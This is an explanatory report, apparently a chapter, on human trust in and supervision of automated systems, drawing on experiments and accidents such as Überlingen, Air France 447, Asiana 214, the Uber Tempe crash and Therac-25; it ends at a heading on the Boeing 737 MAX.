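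Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means taking silence as a sign that all is well. This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than the one used elsewhere in this report. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found in an experiment that misses mainly affected reliance, while false alarms damaged both. This makes sense, because false alarms give an operator reason to doubt the system in general.

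When danger is rare, even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. A system might detect 99% of dangerous approaches and sound by mistake on only 1% of safe ones. If one approach in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 approaches the system will produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten of every 11 alarms will be false. A pilot who learned from experience would expect the next alarm to be false and would usually be right, but ignoring it could kill her.

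Designers can make the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. They can also try to influence what people expect. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, rumours that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the usual slowing of people's responses. This is slightly alarming, because the rumours worked by misleading people about the system.

### Can a poor aid be worse than none?

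Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies that compared people working with and without imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated that aids improve performance when they are right more than about 70% of the time and worsen it when they are right less often. Based on this estimate, Yang and colleagues tested aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

A poor aid does harm when people follow it instead of ignoring it. An operator who is right 85% of the time on her own will be right only 75% of the time if, in a random 40% of cases, she accepts the answer of an aid that is right 60% of the time. Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, presumably because busy people have less time to check its answers.

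The 70% figure is an average across quite different tasks, and there is no reason to expect a sharp boundary there. A person who would be right half the time without help has much more to gain from an aid that is 65% reliable than a person who would be right 95% of the time. Estimates of the reliability below which trust drops rapidly also vary. Lee and See cite estimates of 60%, 70% and 90%, and conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust.

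The figure is especially misleading for rare events. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 100, an alarm with a dead battery is right for 99% of hours, because it is silent whenever nothing is wrong. That is far above the 70% mark, but the alarm is useless because it misses every fault. For a collision warning, operators need to know how many real dangers it catches and how many of its alarms are false.

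People don't always use an automated aid well, even when it is better than no aid. Patton notes that human operators often make the person and machine together less accurate than the machine would be alone, because they reject correct recommendations.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made by a statistical model or by a human, such as forecasts of how well students would do in business school. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. Participants had seen both make mistakes but judged the model more harshly for them. Dietvorst and colleagues called this "algorithm aversion", and it is one reason why people reject good advice.

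Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. They gave participants numerical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants generally moved their own estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Unlike participants in the other set of experiments, most of Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. They were also comparing an algorithm with other people, and their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. People who made forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

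This fits the pasteurisation experiments well. Seeing errors lowers trust, and expertise raises self-confidence. Pilots and doctors have usually seen the machine make mistakes and spent years learning to do the job themselves. So surveys of people who have never used a system probably overestimate how readily professionals will follow it. Saying that you prefer automation is also weak evidence that you will rely on it. Lee and See cite work in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to disregard the automated aids.

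Algorithm aversion can be reasonable. A single error might show that the machine lacks some common knowledge and will fail again in similar cases, whereas a person would learn from it. An experienced doctor who has seen a program miss an obvious tumour could reasonably trust it less afterwards. But this reasoning doesn't justify the aversion of participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen the model do better overall and earned money for accuracy.

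People also seem to judge a machine by the final outcome. Yang and colleagues gave 75 adults a 40-question picture memory test. For each question, participants answered, saw a computer's suggestion, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. Wrong suggestions reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and correct suggestions raised it more when the person's first answer had been wrong. Wrong suggestions changed trust more than correct ones did, as in the pasteurisation plant.

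In a hospital, a program's mistake may barely affect anyone's trust if a nurse catches it, but the same mistake may end the program's use if it reaches a patient. Part of this difference is a bias, because a wrong suggestion is equally informative about the program whether or not anyone acts on it. Keeping a log of the mistakes that people catch would give a fairer picture of the program's reliability.

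### The F-16 that pulls itself out of a dive

F-16 pilots have largely accepted a computer that can take the controls, even though fighter pilots are confident in their flying and unlikely to welcome such a system. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot.

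The system's designers wanted it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot's work, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore waits to act until roughly the last second and a half in which recovery is possible. A competent, attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then, so she rarely experiences an unwanted intervention. The pilot can also override it. Waiting this long means the system will fail to prevent some crashes but will raise very few false alarms, which is probably a good trade if pilots would otherwise switch it off.

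The system's successes are also easy to recognise. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground faster than sound until the system pulled it up. A warning alone could not have helped him while he was unconscious. By 2019 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped to develop the system, credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents.

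Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year in service of the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had performed reliably and saved lives. They also tended to blame its faults on hardware, so faults did not make them doubt its basic approach. The study may overstate their trust, since at least one of the researchers worked for the Air Force laboratory that had helped to develop the system, and pilots might be reluctant to criticise something that had saved their colleagues. Still, the pilots' response to faults agrees with experimental evidence that people tolerate faults they can explain.

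People do not always trust a machine more after seeing it prevent a bad outcome. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan university courses with an adviser in a simulation. In some versions, the adviser made a mistake and an AI assistant helped to correct it. The mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise trust in the AI. The participants were receiving advice rather than operating the system, and they risked nothing worse than an invalid timetable. A pilot who has seen the video of an unconscious colleague's recovery has a much clearer idea of what would have happened without the machine.

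### When the machine and the controller disagree

Airliners carry another last-defence system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which usually leaves the flying to the pilots. It detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

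On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

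The Tupolev's crew had to choose between TCAS and a controller who appeared to have a view of the whole situation, and the rules at the time were not clear enough about which to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. Crews therefore no longer have to decide whether to trust the machine or the person in the few seconds they have to respond.

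Pilots still do not always comply. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop TCAS, examined how pilots responded to its instructions in the airspace around Boston:

| Pilot's response | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| As fast and as strong as TCAS assumes | 13% |
| In the right direction, but too slow or too gentle | 63% |
| In the opposite direction | 24% |

Some of the pilots who maneuvered opposite to their TCAS instructions had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they could avoid it. They may often have been right, since many alerts concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. But the other crew may be following TCAS instructions that depend on both crews complying. A crew that goes against TCAS can therefore turn another crew's correct response into a collision, whereas an F-16 pilot who overrides the ground-avoidance system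 mainly endangers herself.

The results also show that safety calculations can depend heavily on how operators rely on automation. TCAS is designed for pilots who react within about five seconds. If most react more slowly, it will protect them less than equipment tests suggest. Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself, which removes the pilot's delay but gives the crew one more automatic system to supervise.

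### Feedback, limits and an undo button

The F-16 system performs a narrow task and behaves consistently. Software that advises people on many different cases is harder to judge, because it may do well on some cases and badly on others. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested whether people could learn to tell these cases apart in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). In their study, 418 people in the UK each assessed 15 cases using the output of a program that looks for skin cancer. For each case, they saw a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the program.

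Different groups received different introductions to the program. One group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the program's answer, even though the patient's skin had not changed. Only this introduction reliably brought people's judgements of individual cases closer to the program's actual performance. General examples of confident and unconfident predictions did not reliably do so.

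Going through the 15 cases did not make people's judgements more accurate either, which is unsurprising because they never learned the true diagnoses. They could see whether the program seemed confident but not whether its confidence was justified. In Yang and colleagues' memory test, by contrast, people learned the answer within seconds. Many doctors are more like the first group, because a patient's outcome may take months to appear or another department may see it. These doctors may use a program for years and become familiar with it without learning much about when it fails.

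The participants in the skin cancer study were lay people, so the results may not carry over to dermatologists, who can examine the image and form their own opinion. Even so, a specialist would need feedback to discover that the program does badly on blurred photographs, for example. A hospital could provide it by regularly showing her the confirmed diagnoses alongside the program's answers and her own.

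People also value being able to correct a machine. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a home system that recognises pills and records when someone takes them. The first version asked the user to confirm each entry, the second made entries itself but let the user undo them, and the third was fully automatic. The recognition process was the same in all three. The 53 participants found the fully automatic version less interruptive but rated it lower on trust, autonomy and satisfaction. They preferred a system that saved them effort and still let them correct it.

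Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found something similar in a follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion. People were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments is an easy way to increase use, but the finding does not show that the adjustments improve the results. An undo button on a pill log probably does little harm, but the right to override a collision warning could be fatal, as it was at Überlingen. The value of an override therefore depends on whether the person using it is likely to make a better decision than the machine.

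### Agreement is a poor measure of justified trust

Much of this research aims at calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the machine can do. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers often measure this trust by counting how many times people agree with the machine. Agreement is easy to count, but the count can hide large differences in judgement.

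Suppose two doctors each use a program that gives the correct yes-or-no answer in 90 cases out of 100, and each follows it in 90 cases and rejects it in ten. The first doctor rejects exactly the ten wrong answers and gets every case right. The second rejects ten answers at random, on average nine correct and one wrong, and so gets about 82 cases right. The second doctor follows the program as often as the first, but would get 90 cases right by always following it.

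A short test can fail to distinguish blind trust from good judgement. If a program is right 98% of the time, there is a 74% chance that it will make no mistakes in 15 cases. A doctor who accepts every answer will then get a perfect score, and so will a colleague who checks each one carefully. To tell them apart, researchers have to include enough cases where the program is wrong, but people may behave differently when mistakes are more common than in real work.

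Yang and colleagues asked people to answer before seeing the machine's suggestion, which separates those who changed their minds from those who would have agreed anyway. But this also makes people think the case through first, which a busy professional might not do, so they may show better judgement in the test than they would at work.

More fundamentally, Benk and Sokol object that calibration requires a correct answer to compare with. They accept the approach for well-defined problems, and collision avoidance is close to one, since the aircraft either needs to climb or it doesn't. But a doctor deciding whether a frail patient should have an operation must weigh a longer life against months of recovery, and the patient's own preferences may change as they talk. A program could predict the patient's chance of survival perfectly and still recommend the wrong choice for her. Counting how often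 the doctor followed its recommendation would reveal very little about whether the doctor was right to trust it.

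## Does a human supervisor make a reliable system safer?

Whether a human supervisor makes a reliable machine safer depends on what she has to do, how often she is right to step in, and whether she can still do the job after years of watching a machine do it. A doctor who rejects a good program's answers at random, for example, will get fewer cases right than the program would on its own.

### Four kinds of supervision

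A supervisor may approve each of the machine's actions in advance, as when a doctor signs every prescription that a program drafts. She may watch the machine work and step in when something looks wrong, as pilots do with an autopilot. She may sit in a remote centre and help only when the machine sends a request, as Waymo's remote assistants do. Or she may review the machine's work afterwards.

Approving each draft gives a supervisor time to think, but she has to look at every one, and signing can become a habit after hundreds of good ones. Live monitoring may require her to notice a problem and act within seconds. Helping only when the machine requests it uses her time much better, but the machine has to detect that it needs help. Her answer can also be wrong, as with the school bus in Austin, or late, if a power cut makes a whole fleet request help at once. Reviewing cases afterwards cannot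 undo any harm, but it may reveal a fault before the machine repeats it thousands of times.

### When stepping in does more harm than good

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its actions wrong. Its supervisor corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct actions. The combined error rate is then e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, where the first term is the errors she leaves in place and the second is the errors she adds.

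The same supervisor can lower an unreliable machine's error rate and raise a reliable one's. Suppose she corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct actions. Over 1,000 actions, a machine with a 20% error rate makes 200 errors. She corrects 120 and adds 16, which lowers the rate to 9.6%. A machine with a 1% error rate makes ten errors. She corrects six and adds about 20, which raises the rate to about 2.4%. She is equally skilled in both cases, but the reliable machine makes too few errors for her corrections to outweigh the errors she adds.

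A supervisor reduces errors only if she corrects more than she adds, so ec must be greater than (1 − e)f. The break-even point is therefore f = ce/(1 − e). The table shows how quickly it falls as the machine improves, with c fixed at 60%.

| Machine's error rate | Combined error rate if f is 2% | Supervision helps only if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
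| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.06% |

If a machine gets 1% of its actions wrong, even a human supervisor who caught every error would have to wrongly override fewer than about one in 100 of its correct actions to lower the overall error rate.

The formula counts all errors equally, which can make supervision look worse than it is. Over 10,000 actions by the machine with a 1% error rate, the supervisor would correct 60 errors and add 198. If one machine error in ten would kill someone, but only one wrong override in 1,000 would, she would prevent six deaths and cause about 0.2. A test driver who often brakes for no reason may therefore still make the car safer. Supervision can also be worse than the formula suggests when a wrong override is deadly, as it was at Überlingen.

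The formula also does not account for errors that the person and the machine share. Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of mistakes that look odd and 10% of those that look plausible. If five in eight mistakes look odd, she catches 60% overall. Once engineers have fixed the odd ones, she catches only 10% of the rest. A supervisor's success with an early version of a machine may therefore be a poor guide to her value with a later one.

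Having the supervisor review only doubtful cases can prevent many of her wrong overrides. Suppose the machine with the 1% error rate flags 200 of its 10,000 cases, and these contain 40 of its 100 errors. The supervisor corrects 24 of the 40 and wrongly overrides about three of the 160 correct answers. The total falls from 100 errors to about 79, whereas it would rise to about 238 if she checked every case. This depends on how accurately the machine flags its likely errors, and the supervisor never sees the 60 errors it doesn't flag.

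### Bainbridge's ironies

In practice, c and f are not fixed, because working beside a machine changes the supervisor. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why designers should expect this. A designer may automate a process because he thinks its operators are unreliable, but he leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate and expects them to take over when the automation fails.

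When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so she needs more skill than usual. But she has had less practice, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while one who is out of practice may overshoot and make it swing back and forth. She then has to work out whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own correction.

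The supervisor also lacks a detailed picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine can't prepare this way.

Watching for failures is hard. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can detect failures, but someone has to notice if the alarm itself fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the task, the operator may have no sound basis for judging the computer's decisions.

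A good automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. She also noted the irony that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise on the job.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and measures none of these effects itself. *The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 reply, argues in the operators' favour that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own remedies would work without it. Bainbridge had noticed something similar about written procedures. They cannot cover every situation, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill the gaps.

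### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system detected and corrected malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures, an effect the researchers called complacency.

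Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail about an experiment of this kind with 24 people. Gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. The consistent system corrected the same number in every block, either 14 or nine, while the variable system alternated between the two. After the fourth block, people with the variable system caught more than 80% of its failures, but detection remained low among people with the consistent system.

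Whether the consistent system was good or bad made no significant difference to how well people caught its failures. Even people whose system failed seven times in ten minutes became poor at catching them. But only about six people were tested at each level of consistent reliability, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The group that had used the consistent system improved but never caught up with the other group.

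The researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so neglecting the gauges was partly reasonable. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however consistent the system was. Giving a supervisor nothing else to do may not be enough in real operation, where failures may be months apart instead of minutes. Electronics360 reported on an experiment in which 60 people monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes without having to steer or brake. Their accuracy in spotting hazards fell by 7% to 21% during the drive.

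### Following the machine's mistakes

People can also rely on a machine without checking it, even when evidence that it is wrong is available to them. Researchers call this automation bias. It includes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simple flying tasks that required them to respond to 100 events. Half the students had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments never were.

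Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Warning people that a machine is fallible may therefore do little good.

In this research, students with an imperfect aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses among the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer among the other 12. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, say that people with the aid performed worse than people without one, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

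The aid was wrong on 12% of events. Students corrected about 47% of its errors and failed to follow about 5.6% of its correct announcements. With these numbers, the formula gives a combined error rate of 11.3%. A machine that acted on the aid's output alone would have had an error rate of 12%, so the students' supervision removed less than one error per 100 events.

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in *Automation Bias*, a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to flag. When a false message reported an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Qadir and Mumtaz attribute the pilots' error rates to Skitka's experiment with students,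 but the students' rates were 41% and 65%.

A second person did not help much either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, so could not monitor full-time. Neither telling students that they must check the aid nor displaying "Verify" with each instruction made a significant difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors.

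A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems in which attention is central. This view fits the experiments well and suggests that changing supervisors' tasks will achieve more than telling them to be careful.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The autopilot had been flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet, and the crew were supposed to monitor it and take over if it disconnected. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012.

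The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The co-pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.

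A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings recovered in about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected and could not work out what was happening. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. The co-pilot then correctly lowered the nose, which made the warning start again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

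The crew needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the airspeed readings recovered. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. They had to diagnose a confusing fault, at night and in turbulence, while doing a task they had hardly ever done. Bainbridge had described almost exactly this combination of a difficult problem and too little practice 26 years earlier.

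### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The airport's radio guidance for the descent path was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye. The captain at the controls was new to the Boeing 777. An instructor beside him was supposed to monitor the flight, and a third pilot sat behind them.

The aircraft was too high. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the captain selected an autopilot mode that started a climb towards a previously set altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. He didn't realise that doing this in the selected mode also stopped the automatic throttle from controlling speed.

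All three pilots believed the automatic throttle would maintain the target speed of 137 knots. At 500 feet the descent was still too steep, and the airline's rules required them to abandon the landing. They continued, and the speed fell more than 30 knots below the target. The instructor tried to climb away when the aircraft was below 100 feet, but it was too late, and the tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway. The NTSB counted three deaths among the 307 people aboard, although Ong and colleagues report four.

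The pilots could have seen the problem on the airspeed display. The NTSB blamed their poor monitoring and late decision to climb away, but it also criticised the complexity of the automatic controls and how Boeing and Asiana had explained them. Asiana encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights. Three pilots can still make the same mistake if they all misunderstand the automation in the same way.

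### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A test operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if the car made a mistake.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

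The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent unnecessary braking, so the car began to slow and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator took the wheel just before the impact and braked after it. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

The operator had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react to Herzberg, so her inattention was a serious failure. But Uber relied on one person to keep watching a car that usually drove itself acceptably. It had removed the second person from each test car several months earlier. Cameras in the cars could have shown whether operators were watching the road, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

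### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that blame after such accidents tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because he or she absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 is one of the main examples in her 2019 paper on the idea.

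The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument fairly well. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Accepting Elish's argument doesn't mean excusing the operator, who did neglect her job, but it does raise the question of whether an ordinary person could have done that job reliably for months.

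Blaming the supervisor can also distort the reliability record. If a company classifies a crash as human error, it may leave out the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, even though the software would have failed the same way with nobody at the wheel.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Accident investigations show how supervision fails but not how often it succeeds, because nobody investigates a flight on which the pilot corrected the autopilot in time. Experiments give a fairer estimate of supervision's average effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

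People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Adding the AI usually improved performance when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered it when the AI was better. Combining the two tended to lower performance on tasks that involved making decisions and raise it on tasks that involved creating something.

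This agrees with the formula, in which a supervisor has little to correct when the machine is good. Doctors also sometimes override AI advice that is better than their own judgment. A hospital that would otherwise have no AI could still benefit from pairing doctors with it, since the pair is likely to do better than doctors alone.

The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about how people work with newer systems. They also mostly measured average performance. Almost no experiment would detect the benefit of a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents one catastrophe in a million cases. The meta-analysis is decent evidence against having a person approve every decision of a better machine, but weak evidence against keeping someone available for emergencies.

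### Losing the skill

Four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported that, in examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before. In the three months before, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

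Ong and colleagues describe this as a possible sign of dependence on AI. The doctors were experienced, so a real loss of skill within three months would be worrying. Alternatively, they might have kept the skill but become less attentive because they were used to the AI pointing things out.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so something other than AI may have contributed to the fall in detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics were also busier, doing 1,382 examinations in the later period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 before. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the AI-assisted examinations, also below the original 28.4%. AI usually increases detection, so this suggests that workload or the mix of patients explains at least part of the fall.

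Evidence from pilots is mixed too. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge may have been too pessimistic about physical skill, but she was right to worry about the knowledge needed to diagnose a problem.

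### Practice, simulators and surprise tests

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a similar idea in 1996 by returning an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and those people caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. Ong and colleagues report that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low, and propose a minimum amount of practice without AI for doctors.

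Manual practice in easy conditions would not have prepared the crew of Air France 447 for unreliable airspeed readings at 35,000 feet. Simulators can provide that experience safely. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in them every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. In 2013 the FAA gave US airlines until 2019 to add training in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault.

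Pilots also have a rule that if they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they should reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again. The Asiana crew might have recovered in time if they had controlled the power themselves instead of relying on the automatic throttle.

Surprise tests can show whether a supervisor is still paying attention. Deliberately making the machine fail more often is risky because, as Bainbridge warned, operators will then stop trusting it. Ong and colleagues suggest unannounced periods in which doctors have to work without AI. These don't mislead doctors about how often the AI makes mistakes, but they test how well doctors work alone, not whether they would notice a wrong answer from the AI. To test that, a hospital could use a simulator, or it could add old cases with AI answers known to be wrong to a doctor's work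 and tell her about each one immediately afterwards.

Such tests would also supply the numbers for the formula. If a doctor catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate of correction is probably between 46% and 74%. Wrong overrides are harder to measure because the acceptable rate is so low. For the machine with a 1% error rate, the doctor breaks even if she wrongly overrides 0.6% of correct answers. To show that her rate is lower than that, she would have to accept about 500 correct answers in a row. Few hospitals test doctors in a comparable way. Ong and colleagues name Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease as one of the few programmes that regularly measure their human graders' accuracy.

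## What do accidents do to trust, and what restores it?

Planting known errors can show whether a doctor would notice them, but accidents reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. After an accident, everyone who depends on the system has to decide how much less to trust it. The other things they learn from the accident are often more useful than the higher failure count.

### How much should one accident matter?

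If an aircraft type has had ten crashes in 100 million flights, an eleventh raises its crash rate by only a tenth. A new type has flown much less, so one crash can change an estimate of its safety far more. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a new version of an aircraft is as safe as the old one, which crashes once in 10 million flights, and sees a 1% chance that it has a hidden fault that will make it crash once in 100,000. If it crashes once in its first 100,000 flights, she should raise that chance to 27%, because this result is about 37 times as likely with the fault as without it. A second crash in the next 100,000 flights should raise it to 93%.

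The cause of an accident can matter more to trust than the number of accidents. If investigators trace a crash to one mechanic's mistake, the risk on other aircraft of that type is about the same as before, but if the cause is a software fault, every aircraft running that software has it. Investigators may also find that the good safety record came from an earlier model in which the part that failed was different.

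### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by the Canadian company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the history.

AECL had reused software from its earlier machines, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, independent circuits that prevented the beam from firing when the machine was set up wrongly. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20 turned out to have one of the same software faults, but there the fault only blew fuses, so the machine's safe record had depended on the interlocks as well as the software.

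The fault appeared when an operator selected the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the machine could fire a beam roughly 100 times too strong. Operators became more likely to trigger the fault as practice made them faster. After two overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault by rehearsing the keystrokes until they could type them quickly enough.

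After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL wrongly suspected a switch, modified the machines and claimed that they were at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner recount that a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, injured another patient that December. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury, partly because there had apparently been no similar injuries. The company was using the machine's apparently clean record to dismiss an accident that belonged in that record.

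Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pressed AECL for repairs, however, and in February 1987, after a different software fault had caused another overdose in Yakima, it recommended that hospitals stop using the machine. AECL's final repair plan that summer included independent hardware to shut off the beam. This protected patients from faults that nobody had found yet, which correcting the two known ones could not do. But in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so they are not independent of it.

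### The Boeing 737 MAX

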